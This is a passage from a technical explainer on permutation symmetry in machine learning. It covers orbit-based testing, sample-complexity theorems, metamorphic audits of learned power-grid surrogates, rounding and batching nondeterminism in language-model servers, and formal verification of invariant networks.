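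Sorting a set of test points therefore never increases the fill distance. Chaimanowong and Zhu also prove that for some sets, sorting divides the fill distance by at least (n!)^(1/n), which is about 1.8 for three speeds and 4.5 for ten. The region for ten speeds is 3.6 million times smaller, but the guaranteed improvement in spacing for these sets is only 4.5-fold because the reduction in volume is spread over ten dimensions.

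Closer spacing helps only if the output can't change much between neighboring test points. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, an untested scene's output differs from that of the nearest test point by at most L times the fill distance. Without such a limit, covering the region requires a formal proof, because no finite number of tests is enough.

When each vehicle has several numbers, the tester can still cover every orbit by sorting the rows by the first number. But sorting can place two nearly identical scenes far apart, as in Duan and colleagues' example of two vehicles that swap rows. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025) analyses a representation that sorts the entities along many directions. With enough directions, it distinguishes all orbits and distorts the distances between them only by bounded factors, but the representation's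 length grows with the cube of the number of entities.

### Other orbits and other numbers of entities

Invariance does not restrict how the output changes from one orbit to another. With a yes-or-no output, there are 2²⁸⁶ invariant functions on the ten-vehicle scenes, one for each way of assigning answers to the 286 orbits. One of these functions is right on 285 orbits but misses a collision on the last, which might be seven vans and three motorcycles. *On Quantum Learning Advantage Under Symmetries* (2026) reports that when there are many orbits and none is much more probable than the others, symmetric functions correlate little with one another, which makes them hard for a broad class of classical methods to learn.

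Results for ten vehicles also don't cover eleven, because reordering a list never changes its length. Suppose one entry of φ in a Deep Sets network is 1 for every vehicle, so that the sum includes the number of vehicles. Then ρ could return the right answer for up to ten vehicles and zero for more. The network would be exactly invariant and pass every ten-vehicle test, but miss every collision in scenes with eleven. Testing all scenes with one to ten vehicles of four kinds takes exactly 1,000 tests, and including eleven vehicles adds another 364.

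Extra assumptions about the function can connect its behavior for different numbers of inputs. *Invariant Kernels* (2025) shows that the number of coefficients in a permutation-invariant polynomial depends on its degree and not on the number of inputs. An ordinary polynomial of degree two in ten vehicles' speeds has 66 coefficients. An invariant one has only four, which multiply a constant, the sum of the speeds, the square of that sum and the sum of the squares. With eleven speeds, there are still four, but their values may change. For example, the average speed is the sum times 1/10 for ten vehicles and the sum times 1/11 for eleven. To predict the output for eleven vehicles, a tester who knows only the values for ten would also need to know how they depend on the number of vehicles.

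### Random testing

When there are too many orbits to test, the tester has to sample. Suppose the model fails on a share p of scenes, and the tester draws N scenes independently at random. The probability that all N pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than 5% if p is greater than about 3/N. So if all N pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 3,000 tests, that bound is about 0.1%.

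This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so reducing 10²⁰ lists to 4.3 × 10¹³ orbits doesn't tighten it. A tester who wants to estimate the average failure rate needs as many random tests as before. The reduction does help a tester who can cover every orbit. For ten vehicles of those four kinds, 286 tests that cover each orbit once and all pass rule out any failure, provided the model is deterministic. After 286 random scenes all pass, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

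Symmetry also rules out failures that occur only in some orders. An order-dependent model might handle any ten different vehicles correctly in every order except one. In random orders, it would fail about once in 3.6 million tests, so 3,000 tests would almost certainly find no failures, even though every scene has an order that makes the model fail. An invariant model fails on a scene in every order or in none, so the 3/N bound also limits the share of scenes on which it fails in at least one order.

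In both cases, the bound applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. A tester who picks uniformly from the 286 orbits will draw a scene with ten buses once in 286 draws on average. If each vehicle were independently and equally likely to be any of the four kinds, such a scene would occur on average once in 1,048,576 scenes. To estimate a failure rate on real roads from a list of orbits, the tester has to weight each orbit by how often it occurs there.

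### Fewer training examples

Symmetry can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves that building symmetry into linear models improves generalisation. It notes that most earlier theory compared only worst-case bounds, so it remained possible that models might learn the symmetry from ordinary training on common kinds of data and gain nothing from having it built in.

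In their permutation example, each input is a list of n independent, normally distributed numbers. The correct output is a multiple of their sum, plus noise with variance σ². Least squares fits a separate weight to each position, and replacing all the weights with their average makes the model invariant. With m training examples, where m is greater than n + 1, this lowers the expected squared error by

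σ²(n − 1)/(m − n − 1).

The n − 1 appears because an invariant linear model has one free weight instead of n, so fitting the unconstrained model to the data can move its weights away from the correct values in n − 1 more directions. For ten inputs, the improvement is 0.23σ² with 50 examples but only 0.009σ² with 1,000.

The factor n! appears when the model is more flexible. Kernel regression predicts an output by weighting the training examples according to their similarity to the new input. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, showed that making the similarity measure invariant effectively multiplies the number of training examples by a factor that approaches the number of permitted reorderings as the sample grows. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel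 Regression*, extended this to a much wider range of inputs and symmetries. For sets of n entities, m examples effectively count as m × n!, so 1,000 scenes with ten vehicles would be as useful as 3.6 billion with an ordinary kernel method. They also proved that no other method can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

However, 3.6 million times as much data improves accuracy by a much smaller factor. Bietti and colleagues obtain the full gain only for large enough samples, and the error falls slowly when there are many inputs. If we know only that the target function can't change faster than some fixed rate, their bound on the squared error is proportional to m^(−2/(n+1)). For ten inputs, the extra data reduces this bound by a factor of only about 16.

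The theorems also depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Tahmasebi and Jegelka assume independent examples, a fixed number of entities, and a smooth target function that is exactly invariant. They suggest that results on kernels are relevant to neural networks because some networks behave like kernels in certain regimes, but many practical networks fall outside them. The gain also depends on the data arriving in many different orders. If the car's software already sorts the vehicles by distance, an ordinary model has to learn only the sorted lists, so building in the symmetry saves far fewer examples.

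Averaging a kernel over n! orders is impractical, so more recent work examines how much computation exact invariance requires. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of reorderings. But it guarantees only the same error as kernel regression without the invariance, so it doesn't provably reduce the training data needed. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of transformations, so the method also works for infinite sets of them, such as rotations. The algorithm draws a small random set of transformations and keeps only the functions they leave unchanged. With high probability, all the other transformations leave those functions unchanged too.

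Soleymani and colleagues also consider a learner who knows only that the true symmetry is contained in a larger finite group of transformations. If the true symmetry makes up a large enough share of this group, their algorithm finds it with high probability. For models with finitely many features, the amount of data needed grows at the same rate as if the learner had known the symmetry.

None of these theorems reduces the number of tests. They bound a model's expected error, averaged over random training sets and random scenes, and a model with a low average error can still fail on a rare scene. The orbit count needs no assumptions about training data or smoothness, and applies even to an invariant network with random weights. An invariant network trained on a billion scenes needs the same 286 tests as one trained on a thousand, and 3,000 random tests without a failure give the same 0.1%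 bound for both.

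## How do you test whether a whole system respects the symmetry?

Testing one list from each orbit is enough only if the whole system is invariant, and an equivariant network inside the system doesn't guarantee this. A tester can look for violations with *metamorphic testing*, which runs a program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs follow a rule for how they should be related, called a *metamorphic relation*. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Chen, Cheung and Yiu in 1998. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input, which helps when correct answers take a lot of computation.

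### Transform, run, undo, compare

One example is *AC optimal power flow*, the task of choosing a power grid's generator outputs and voltages to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping all the equipment within its limits. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict the solution faster than a conventional solver. The model receives the grid as a set of tables, including one that lists the *buses* (the points where lines, generators and loads connect) and one that lists the lines between them. The numbering of the buses is arbitrary, so renumbering them should only reorder the predictions.

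Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, describe the test for three buses stored in the new order (3, 1, 2). With invented voltages, it works like this:

1. Transform the input. Bus 3 moves to the first row, bus 1 to the second and bus 2 to the third. Every other table that mentions a bus has to change too, so a line from bus 1 to bus 3 becomes a line from bus 2 to bus 1. Otherwise the tables would describe a different grid.
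2. Run the model on both versions. Suppose it predicts voltages of (1.02, 0.99, 1.01) for the original and (1.01, 1.02, 0.96) for the renumbered grid.
3. Undo the transformation on the output. The old bus 1 is now second, bus 2 is third and bus 3 is first, so the restored predictions are (1.02, 0.96, 1.01).
4. Compare the two lists against a tolerance. Buses 1 and 3 match, but bus 2 differs by 0.03, which makes the average difference 0.01. Peng and Nair's tolerance for this average is one millionth, so the model fails by a factor of 10,000.

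In symbols, the test compares P⁻¹f(Px) with f(x), where P⁻¹ reverses the reordering P. Without the third step, even a perfectly equivariant model would fail, because its output for the renumbered grid would be (1.01, 1.02, 0.99). An invariant output, such as the total cost, doesn't need to be reversed.

A pass covers only the numberings tested, and a grid with 14 buses has 14!, or about 87 billion.

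Some software libraries include such checks. e3nn's *Equivariance Testing* documents a function that reports the largest difference between transforming the input and transforming the output. Another can generate random inputs and compare this difference with a threshold suited to the precision of the numbers. These functions test rotations, reflections and translations, but the same method works for permutations. The check covers only the function that the programmer passes to it, so if that function is the network alone, the code that prepares its inputs remains untested.

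### Two audits of power-grid models

Two audits from November 2026 tested the whole path from the grid's tables to the restored predictions. In one, Peng and Nair tested two released, trained models and 15 untrained networks that represented known designs or isolated one design choice. They tested each of these 17 configurations on 13 relations. Some relations reorder the buses, the generators or the rows of the line table. Others describe the same grid in other ways, for example by splitting a load in half or adding a load that draws no power.

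All 17 configurations failed at least six relations. This was still true when the tolerance was ten times tighter or looser, and when it was a thousand times looser, every configuration still failed at least four. But this result is mostly about symmetries other than permutation. The six relations that every configuration failed include the added empty load, the split load and a change in which bus serves as the reference for voltage angles, and none of the six is a pure reordering.

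Eight of the 17 configurations failed when the buses were renumbered, including some whose graph layers were equivariant. All eight used something derived from the bus numbers or from the eigenvectors of the graph. Adding eigenvectors to the inputs of a message-passing network that had passed the test made it fail.

Designers add eigenvectors because message passing carries information only between neighbors, while an eigenvector can describe a node's place in the whole graph. The eigenvectors come from the *Laplacian*, a matrix with each node's number of neighbors on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. For three buses in a row, it is

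| | Bus 1 | Bus 2 | Bus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bus 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bus 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1) gives (1, 0, −1) again, so this is an eigenvector, and so is (−1, 0, 1). Software returns one of the two, and which one can depend on the order of the rows. Renumbering the grid can therefore change bus 1's coordinate from 1 to −1. The network then receives different numbers for the same bus, so its answer can change even though the network itself respects the symmetry.

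The choice of eigenvectors can even depend on the hardware. In a separate experiment, Peng and Nair trained a network with eigenvectors computed on a graphics processor (GPU). When they computed the eigenvectors on an ordinary processor instead, the same trained network's average error rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885.

### Tracing the faults to preprocessing

The other audit, *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026), examined Microsoft's released grid model, GridSFM-Open, in more detail. Renumbering a standard 14-bus grid changed one of the model's predictions of reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltage, by 0.30 per unit (30 megavolt-amperes reactive), about 30,000 times the tolerance for a single prediction. Reordering the rows of the line table changed a prediction by 0.60 per unit. The 14-bus grid is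 below the model's stated range of at least 500 buses, but the model also failed both tests on grids within that range.

To locate the cause, Nair and colleagues compared the intermediate values of the two runs at successive depths in the network, then replaced the renumbered run's values with those from the original run. Replacing the features nearly eliminated the discrepancy, which traced it to the code that computes them. The two audits found six ways the order of the tables affected the features.

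| Feature | How order affects it |
|---|---|
| Direction of each line around a closed loop | The code chose a plus or minus sign using bus numbers. Renumbering the 14-bus grid flipped 13 of 25 signs. |
| Distance to selected "landmark" buses | The code chose up to 64 landmarks partly by bus number. One renumbering of a 500-bus grid changed 62 of 64. |
| Direction of power flow | The code took the sign of flows that were almost zero, so rounding errors could turn −1 into 1. |
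| The set of closed loops | The code found loops with a procedure that depended on the order of the line table. |
| Transformer properties | An indexing bug made the code read them from rows of the line table. |
| Links from generators and other components to their buses | The code assumed that the rows of each link table were in the same order as the components. |

The network contributed much less to the problem. Peng and Nair found that shuffling the line rows after computing the features did not change the predictions. As with stacked layers, the whole pipeline is equivariant if both the preprocessing and the network are. But if renumbering the buses does more than reorder the features, the predictions may not match even when the network is equivariant.

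Nair and colleagues removed these failures without retraining. When they used each line's stored direction to choose its loop sign, the largest discrepancy in the 14-bus example fell from 0.296 to less than a millionth. After they added two more patches and a fixed rule for sorting the tables, the model passed the renumbering test on all four grids used in the repair experiments, and reordering the line table had no effect.

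However, the trained weights may have adapted to the faulty features. The researchers could confirm on only one of the four grids that the repaired model's error stayed within 10% of the original's. After further training, the repaired model met this standard in 46 of 48 comparisons. But when the original model received the same further training, the repaired one missed the standard in 5 to 11 of the 16 comparisons in each training run. The repair made the predictions consistent, but may have made them somewhat less accurate.

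### Testing with random weights

A built-in guarantee of symmetry covers every setting of the weights, so one violation at any setting disproves it. Testers can therefore look for violations in an untrained model. Peng and Nair did this with random weights for 15 of their 17 configurations.

Passing this screen doesn't prove that the symmetry is built in, because a violation may occur only with other weights or inputs. For example, a model that uses the first 64 buses as landmarks will use every bus in a 14-bus grid. Renumbering can't change which buses it selects, so the test can reveal the fault only on a grid with more than 64 buses. A network with random weights can also give nearly the same output for every input, and then reordering the input barely changes the output. Proving that a symmetry is built in requires an argument about the code, like the ones for self-attention and Deep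 Sets.

Peng and Nair also compared trained and random versions of GridSFM and of LUMINA, a grid model from Argonne National Laboratory. For each model, the two versions failed the same relations on the audit's summary measure. Training made the discrepancies larger in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM and 50 of 58 for LUMINA, with median increases of 7.5 times and 6.2 times. This may be partly because the outputs of random networks vary so little.

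In Peng and Nair's experiments, training on transformed grids reduced the median discrepancy for each of four models, but the reduced medians were still between 563 and 1,260 times the tolerance.

### When does a violation imply a wrong answer?

A violation proves that the output depends on how the tester described the problem. Both answers may still be correct, because some problems have several correct answers. Suppose two generators at the same bus have the same constant cost per megawatt and must supply 100 megawatts between them. Splitting the load 60/40 costs the same as splitting it 40/60. If renumbering the generators changes a model's prediction from one split to the other, the model fails the test even though both predictions are optimal.

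Nair and colleagues prove how large a discrepancy must be to imply an error. Let δ be the distance between the two predictions after undoing the transformation, and D the largest distance between any two correct answers. Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances from each prediction to the nearest correct answer. One route from the first prediction to the second goes through these two correct answers. Its length is at most e₁ + D + e₂, and it can't be shorter than the direct distance, so

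δ ≤ e₁ + D + e₂.

The two errors therefore add up to at least δ − D, and the larger one is at least

(δ − D)/2.

In the three-bus example, the predictions for bus 2 were 0.99 and 0.96, so δ = 0.03. If there is only one correct voltage, D = 0 and at least one prediction is wrong by 0.015 or more. If the correct voltages range from 0.97 to 0.98, D = 0.01 and the guaranteed error falls to 0.01. If they span 0.03 or more, both predictions might be correct. You can't tell from the bound which prediction has the larger error.

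D is difficult to calculate because nobody has a complete list of the correct answers. Nair and colleagues estimated it by running a conventional solver from 27 starting points on each of 15 scenarios. On all but the largest grid, the near-optimal solutions differed by at most 0.000024 in any component. If D is 0.000024, the discrepancy of 0.296 on the 14-bus grid means that one of the two predictions was wrong by at least 0.148 per unit, or about 15 megavolt-amperes reactive. Of the 106 combinations of released model, grid and relation that failed, 105 had a positive estimated lower bound on the error. These bounds would be too high if the solver missed correct answers that lie farther apart.

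A simpler check had already revealed errors in these models. Nair and colleagues examined 7,140 distinct predictions, and every one violated the power balance at some bus by more than 0.51 per unit. The metamorphic tests were more useful for finding which parts of the code made the predictions inconsistent.

The bound is stronger when the tester compares the objective values of two valid solutions. No valid solution can have a value below the minimum, so the higher value must exceed the minimum by at least the difference between the two. For example, if a model finds a 102-kilometre tour of some cities and a 105-kilometre tour after the tester renumbers them, the second tour is at least 3 kilometres longer than the shortest possible tour.

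### Routes and independent sets

Nair and colleagues used this comparison to test POMO, a neural network that looks for short tours through a set of cities. Renumbering the cities never changed the tour's length in 3,000 tests. Rotating or reflecting the map changed it in 12.7% of tests with 20 cities, 50.1% with 50 and 89.5% with 100. These results fit the network's design, since its encoder is equivariant to permutations but not to rotations.

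With 100 cities, the tours were still only 0.348% longer on average than the shortest possible ones. A high violation rate can therefore occur alongside small errors, so a tester needs to report the size of the discrepancies too. POMO can also process all eight rotations and reflections of a square map and keep the shortest tour. Apart from rounding, the tour length then doesn't depend on which of the eight versions the tester supplies.

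On a related problem, in which vehicles with limited capacity deliver to 100 customers, POMO passed all 958 renumbering tests. Rotating or reflecting the map changed the cost in 95.7% of tests, with a median change of 0.35% of the reference cost.

The audit also tested DIFUSCO, which looks for the largest *independent set* in a graph, the largest group of nodes with no edges between them. DIFUSCO starts from random noise and refines it into a choice of nodes, so a fair renumbering test has to move each node's noise along with the node. If both runs just start from the same random seed, the noise stays with the position in the list, and this mistake changed the size of the chosen set in 36.4% of renumberings. When the noise moved with the nodes, DIFUSCO passed all 250 tests.

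In 35.6% of tests, adding a separate, unconnected graph changed how many nodes DIFUSCO chose from one of the two graphs. DIFUSCO scales its final scores using all the nodes in the input, so nodes in one graph can affect choices in the other. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change this scaling, so the permutation test couldn't reveal the problem. Scaling the scores separately within each connected part removed the failures.

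Order dependence also occurs outside neural networks. Nair and colleagues tested a simple rule that repeatedly picks a node with the fewest neighbors and breaks ties by choosing the lowest node number. Renumbering the nodes changed the size of the chosen set in 84.8% of tests.

### Faults that preserve the symmetry

A model can pass every permutation test and still be badly wrong. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a graph network that predicts how a fluid flows around a cylinder. When they renumbered the points at which it predicts the flow, then put the outputs back in the original order, the predictions were exactly the same. They then introduced ten faults, such as doubling the output or swapping its horizontal and vertical velocities. The renumbering test detected none of them, because each fault affected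 the points in the same way whatever their numbers. Two other tests, based on mirror symmetry and the conservation of fluid, together detected five of the ten.

The renumbering test can detect a fault only if the fault depends on how the points are numbered. Li and colleagues showed this by setting the vertical velocity to zero at varying shares of the points, chosen by number. The test detected the fault in all six trained versions of the network when it affected up to 99% of the points. It detected the fault in none of them when every point was affected, because the numbering then made no difference.

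Adding relations doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *NOETHER*, by Li and colleagues, cites a benchmark by Saha and Kanewala in which existing sets of metamorphic relations detected only 14.8% of 709 deliberately faulty versions of classifiers.

### Rounding errors

Even a provably symmetric model can fail a test that requires identical outputs, because computers round the result of each addition. A forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A network that sums over its entities could therefore return different results when the same entities are reordered.

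The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the rounding error but smaller than the faults the tester wants to detect. Nair and colleagues checked their tolerance by running the same tests with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The extra precision shrinks a discrepancy caused by rounding but barely changes one caused by the model's dependence on order. Of the 53 combinations of model and relation they compared, 36 showed only rounding errors and 17 showed real discrepancies. The largest average rounding error was 0.00000018 and the smallest average real discrepancy was 0.0000146, so a tolerance of 0.000001 separated them.

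A fixed tolerance may not suit every input, though, because rounding errors can exceed it on larger grids. For GENCO, a third grid model, 41 of 131 apparent failures were rounding errors.

Rounding can also have large effects if a later step makes a discrete choice. In GridSFM, a tiny error in a flow near zero could reverse the sign of a feature. In a language model, a tiny change in the scores of two nearly tied tokens can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

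### Requests that share a batch

Language-model servers process requests from several users together in a *batch*, but each output should depend only on its own request. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs divide long sums differently depending partly on the size of the batch. The numbers for the same request can therefore be added in a different order when the batch size changes, and the small rounding differences that result can eventually change the text.

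*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from run-to-run nondeterminism, where the output varies even when the request and the rest of the batch are the same. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines concludes that changes in server load, and hence in batch size, are the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying outputs.

*BlockLock* (2026) measured the effect by repeating the same requests while varying the other requests in the batch. With the model Gemma3-4B running on two GPUs, all pairs of runs agreed when each request ran alone. With ordinary batching, agreement fell to 72.4% for batches of two, 43.6% for batches of four and 21.8% for batches of eight.

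Engineers can prevent this by using the same order of addition for every batch size, although *CoRun* (2026) notes that this requires extra work. *Detent* (2026) points out that even if each program uses a fixed order, the server may select a different program for a different batch. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to only some parts of the network, the parts a token uses can also depend on the other requests in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025).

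If a tester reorders the options in a prompt and gets a different answer, the new order may not be the cause. Sending the original prompt several times under the same server conditions shows how often the answer changes without reordering.

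## Does built-in symmetry make formal verification easier?

Formal verification requires a precise statement of the property, which is often hard to write. Bollig notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that defining exactly which pictures show a dog is extremely difficult, and that anyone who could do it probably wouldn't need a neural network. Permutation invariance, however, is easy to state, and a symmetric architecture provides it without any proof about the weights. The symmetry also makes some other properties easier to prove, though how much it helps depends mainly on whether the property concerns every possible scene or only small changes to one scene.

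### Comparing two copies of a network

Many verifiers handle networks whose nonlinearity is max(0, z), known as a *ReLU*. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But m ReLUs have up to 2ᵐ on/off patterns, and in the worst case an exact verifier has to consider them all.

Invariance relates two runs of a network, so the direct way to prove it is to join two copies, give one the list x and the other the reordered list Px, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than some tolerance. This doubles the number of ReLUs. For a network with 21 ReLUs, the number of conceivable on/off patterns rises from about two million to 4.4 trillion.

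Most of those patterns can't occur, because both copies receive the same numbers. Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, use this to group ReLUs into *tie classes*, whose members always receive inputs of the same sign. For example, suppose a network with two inputs has one neuron that computes 1000(x₁ − x₂) and another that computes 1000(x₂ − x₁). If we swap the inputs to the second copy, its second neuron computes exactly what the first neuron computes in the first copy. These two ReLUs are always on or off together, so the pair has two cases to consider instead of four.

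The method works forward through the network, calculating a region at each layer that contains all the values the two copies could produce there. It also works backward from the output, calculating a region at each layer of values that are certain to give matching outputs. If the first region lies inside the second at any layer, the property holds. If this is true at no layer, the method searches for actual inputs that violate the property. The forward region is usually too large and the backward region too small, so the proof can fail without the search finding a violation, and the method then returns "inconclusive".

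Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this on networks with three to ten inputs and 21 to 280 neurons. Each network had one output per input, and the output for the largest input was supposed to be 1. The property they checked was that shifting every input one place along the list, with the last moving to the front, shifts the outputs the same way.

On networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, their method proved the property in 0.07 seconds for three inputs and 2.3 seconds for ten. Marabou, a general verifier run on two copies of the network, took 4.8 seconds for three inputs and timed out after about 100 seconds or more on all the larger networks.

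The method didn't prove any trained network symmetric. In 40 tests, covering eight network sizes with five tolerances each, it found 37 counterexamples and was inconclusive three times. Marabou proved the property in two of the three inconclusive cases, but only with tolerances of 0.7 and 0.9, which are loose for outputs that were supposed to be 0 or 1. The method found no proofs mainly because the trained networks weren't symmetric. One with ten inputs satisfied the property on only 20.8% of test inputs at the tightest tolerance. All the evidence that the method can prove invariance therefore comes from networks that the researchers designed to be symmetric.

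The method was good at finding violations, though, including one that ordinary testing had missed. A trained network with four inputs satisfied the property on 100% of test inputs at a tolerance of 0.9, but both tools found a counterexample in less than half a second.

These experiments also covered only one reordering. In principle, two proofs are enough for all n! orders, one for the shift and one for swapping the first two inputs, because combinations of these two moves produce every order. But if each move can change the output by up to the tolerance, a sequence of ten moves can change it by up to ten times the tolerance.

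A symmetric architecture doesn't need a separate symmetry check for each trained network, because the short proofs for Deep Sets and self-attention cover every input order and every setting of the weights. The proofs remain valid after retraining, whereas a proof about an ordinary network has to be redone for the new weights. Someone still has to check that the code implements the design and that no preprocessing step depends on the input order.

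### Properties of every scene

A symmetric network's other properties still need a proof. Suppose three vehicles each have a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, and we want to prove that the predicted risk is above 0.5 whenever at least one vehicle is faster than 8. For an ordinary network, this takes three queries, because the fast vehicle could be in any of the three rows.

For an invariant network, one query is enough. As in testing, the sorted lists cover all the others, so the verifier has to search only the scenes where

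x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ and x₃ > 8.

These make up a sixth of the original region.

Sorting can also reduce the number of on/off patterns. Suppose the part of a Deep Sets model that encodes each vehicle contains a single ReLU, max(0, x − 5). The network then has three copies of this ReLU, one for each vehicle. At least one vehicle is faster than 8, so at least one copy is on, which leaves seven possible patterns. In the sorted region, x₃'s ReLU is on, and x₁'s can be on only if x₂'s is too, which leaves three.

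However, sorting doesn't remove any ReLUs from ρ, the part of the network that processes the sum. If ρ has 20 ReLUs, there could still be about a million patterns for each of the remaining three. In a large network, most of the difficulty may be in ρ, so a region one-sixth the size won't necessarily take one-sixth of the time to verify.

The shortcut also works for equivariant outputs. Suppose we want to prove that a model never predicts a speed above 20 for any of the three vehicles. It's enough to prove this for the first vehicle across all scenes. If the model could predict 25 for the second vehicle in some scene, swapping the first two rows would give a scene in which it predicts 25 for the first. The other two vehicles are still interchangeable, so we can require x₂ ≤ x₃. We then check one output instead of three over half the region, which is again a sixfold reduction.

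All of this requires the set of scenes and the property to be symmetric too. If a query specifies that the first row is a bus and the other two are motorcycles, the verifier can reorder only the motorcycles. The verifier must also be able to use the condition x₁ ≤ x₂. Some methods describe a set of inputs only by separate lower and upper limits for each number, so they cannot express that one vehicle is slower than another.

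### Proofs about a small region

Many verifiers prove *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one particular input can't change the output much. For the speeds (4, 9, 2), we might prove that the predicted risk stays above 0.5 if each speed changes by up to 0.1.

If the model is invariant, this proof also covers the other five orders. For example, if every entry of a list z is within 0.1 of the matching entry in (2, 4, 9), moving z's first entry to the end gives a list within 0.1 of (4, 9, 2), where we have already proved that the risk is above 0.5. The model gives the same output for both lists, so the risk is above 0.5 for z too. For ten different vehicles, one proof covers 3,628,800 regions. Proving them separately, at one second each, would take 42 days.

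But the first proof is no easier. In every list within 0.1 of (4, 9, 2), the third vehicle is the slowest and the second is the fastest, so the region contains each scene in only one order. Requiring the speeds to be in that order would remove nothing. Symmetry does save some work if two vehicles have almost the same speed, because the region then contains some scenes in two orders.

The first proof can be much harder if the model gets its invariance by averaging the network's output over every ordering of the input, because the verifier then has to analyse all n! runs together.

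*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called GNNV, which starts with a set of possible inputs and calculates a set that contains all the possible outputs. In tests on three-layer networks that predict voltages in power grids with 24, 39 and 118 buses, GNNV checked whether every voltage in the output set was within the safe range.

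GNNV computes the linear steps exactly, including those in which nodes add up messages from their neighbors. The difficulty again comes from the ReLUs, about 160 per node in these networks. Checking every on/off pattern would be infeasible, so GNNV replaces each undecided ReLU with a slightly larger region that contains its true behavior. Its proofs are still valid, but it cannot prove some true properties.

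GNNV also uses the fact that a three-layer network can carry information across at most three edges, so it typically needs to analyse only 15 to 35 buses to check one bus in the 118-bus grid. The average time per grid ranged from 0.2 to 84 seconds, depending on the grid, the task and the size of the perturbation. On the task of predicting the 118-bus grid's state, GNNV verified 91.9% of outputs as safe for the smallest perturbation of the power inputs and 76.8% for the largest, which changed those inputs by about 1%.

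The proofs behind these percentages may not cover independent errors at different buses. Tumlin and colleagues describe each uncertain quantity as having one coefficient that applies to all the buses. If the code follows this description, active power rises and falls together at every bus.

The savings in GNNV come from the limited reach of message passing and from approximating the ReLUs. The calculation doesn't use permutation symmetry, but if the whole system is equivariant, a proof for one numbering of the grid's 118 buses holds for all 118! numberings.

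Another tool, from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), avoids approximating the ReLUs. It handles sum, mean and maximum pooling, and covers both added or deleted edges and changes to node features. The experiments used six datasets and allowed 300 seconds for each node or graph. This tool too starts from a particular graph and allows a limited number of changes to it.

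### Robustness when the output should change

The usual definition of robustness causes problems for tasks with symmetry. It requires that a small change to the input cause only a small change to the output. But reordering a list can change many of its entries without changing the scene it describes, and an equivariant output should be reordered in the same way.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, propose a definition that deals with both problems. Start with an input x and make a small change to get x′. Then, as in a metamorphic test, run the model on a reordered version Px′, undo the reordering on the output, and compare the result with the output for x. A prediction is robust if

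distance(f(x), P⁻¹f(Px′)) ≤ δ

for every x′ within ε of x and for every P.

For example, let x be (4, 9, 2), and suppose a model predicts that the vehicles' speeds a few seconds later will be (5, 8, 3). A sensor error changes the first speed to 4.1, and the software then moves the last vehicle to the front, so the model receives (2, 4.1, 9). If it now predicts (3, 5.2, 8), undoing the reordering gives (5.2, 8, 3), which differs from the original prediction by at most 0.2.

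A model that kept its output at (5, 8, 3) would look perfectly robust under the usual definition. Under this definition, undoing the reordering gives (8, 3, 5), which assigns the right speeds to the wrong vehicles and leaves the prediction for the second vehicle off by 5.

Schuchardt and colleagues reject a simpler definition that compares the two outputs in whichever order makes them most similar, because it would allow the same mistake. The distance between (5, 8, 3) and (8, 3, 5) would be zero, since both lists contain the same numbers.

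If the model has the same equivariance as the task, P⁻¹f(Px′) equals f(x′), and the new definition reduces to the usual one. Existing verifiers can therefore prove that a model meets it without modification, and their proofs also cover renumbered inputs. For example, if a verifier proves that a graph network's predictions don't change when someone adds or removes up to two edges, the proof also covers any graph that becomes the original after changing up to two edges and renumbering the nodes. The smallest number of edge changes needed, allowing for renumbering, is the *graph edit distance*.

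The definition depends on the task's symmetry, which may differ from the model's. If the order of the list carries information, such as a danger ranking, proving that an invariant model's output never changes when the list is reordered only proves that the model ignores information the task requires.

For models that existing verifiers can't handle, Schuchardt and colleagues adapt *randomised smoothing*, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. The smoothed model's output changes less abruptly than the original's, so they can prove robustness without analysing the model's layers. But the noise has to preserve the symmetry. If it were stronger in the first row than in the others, the smoothed model could depend on the order of the rows even if the original didn't.

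### Breaking symmetry in an optimisation solver

The exact graph verifier described above passes its queries to Gurobi, a general solver for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The same kind of solver can search for the graph that a trained network scores highest. A chemist might use this search to design a molecule, with one variable for each possible bond.

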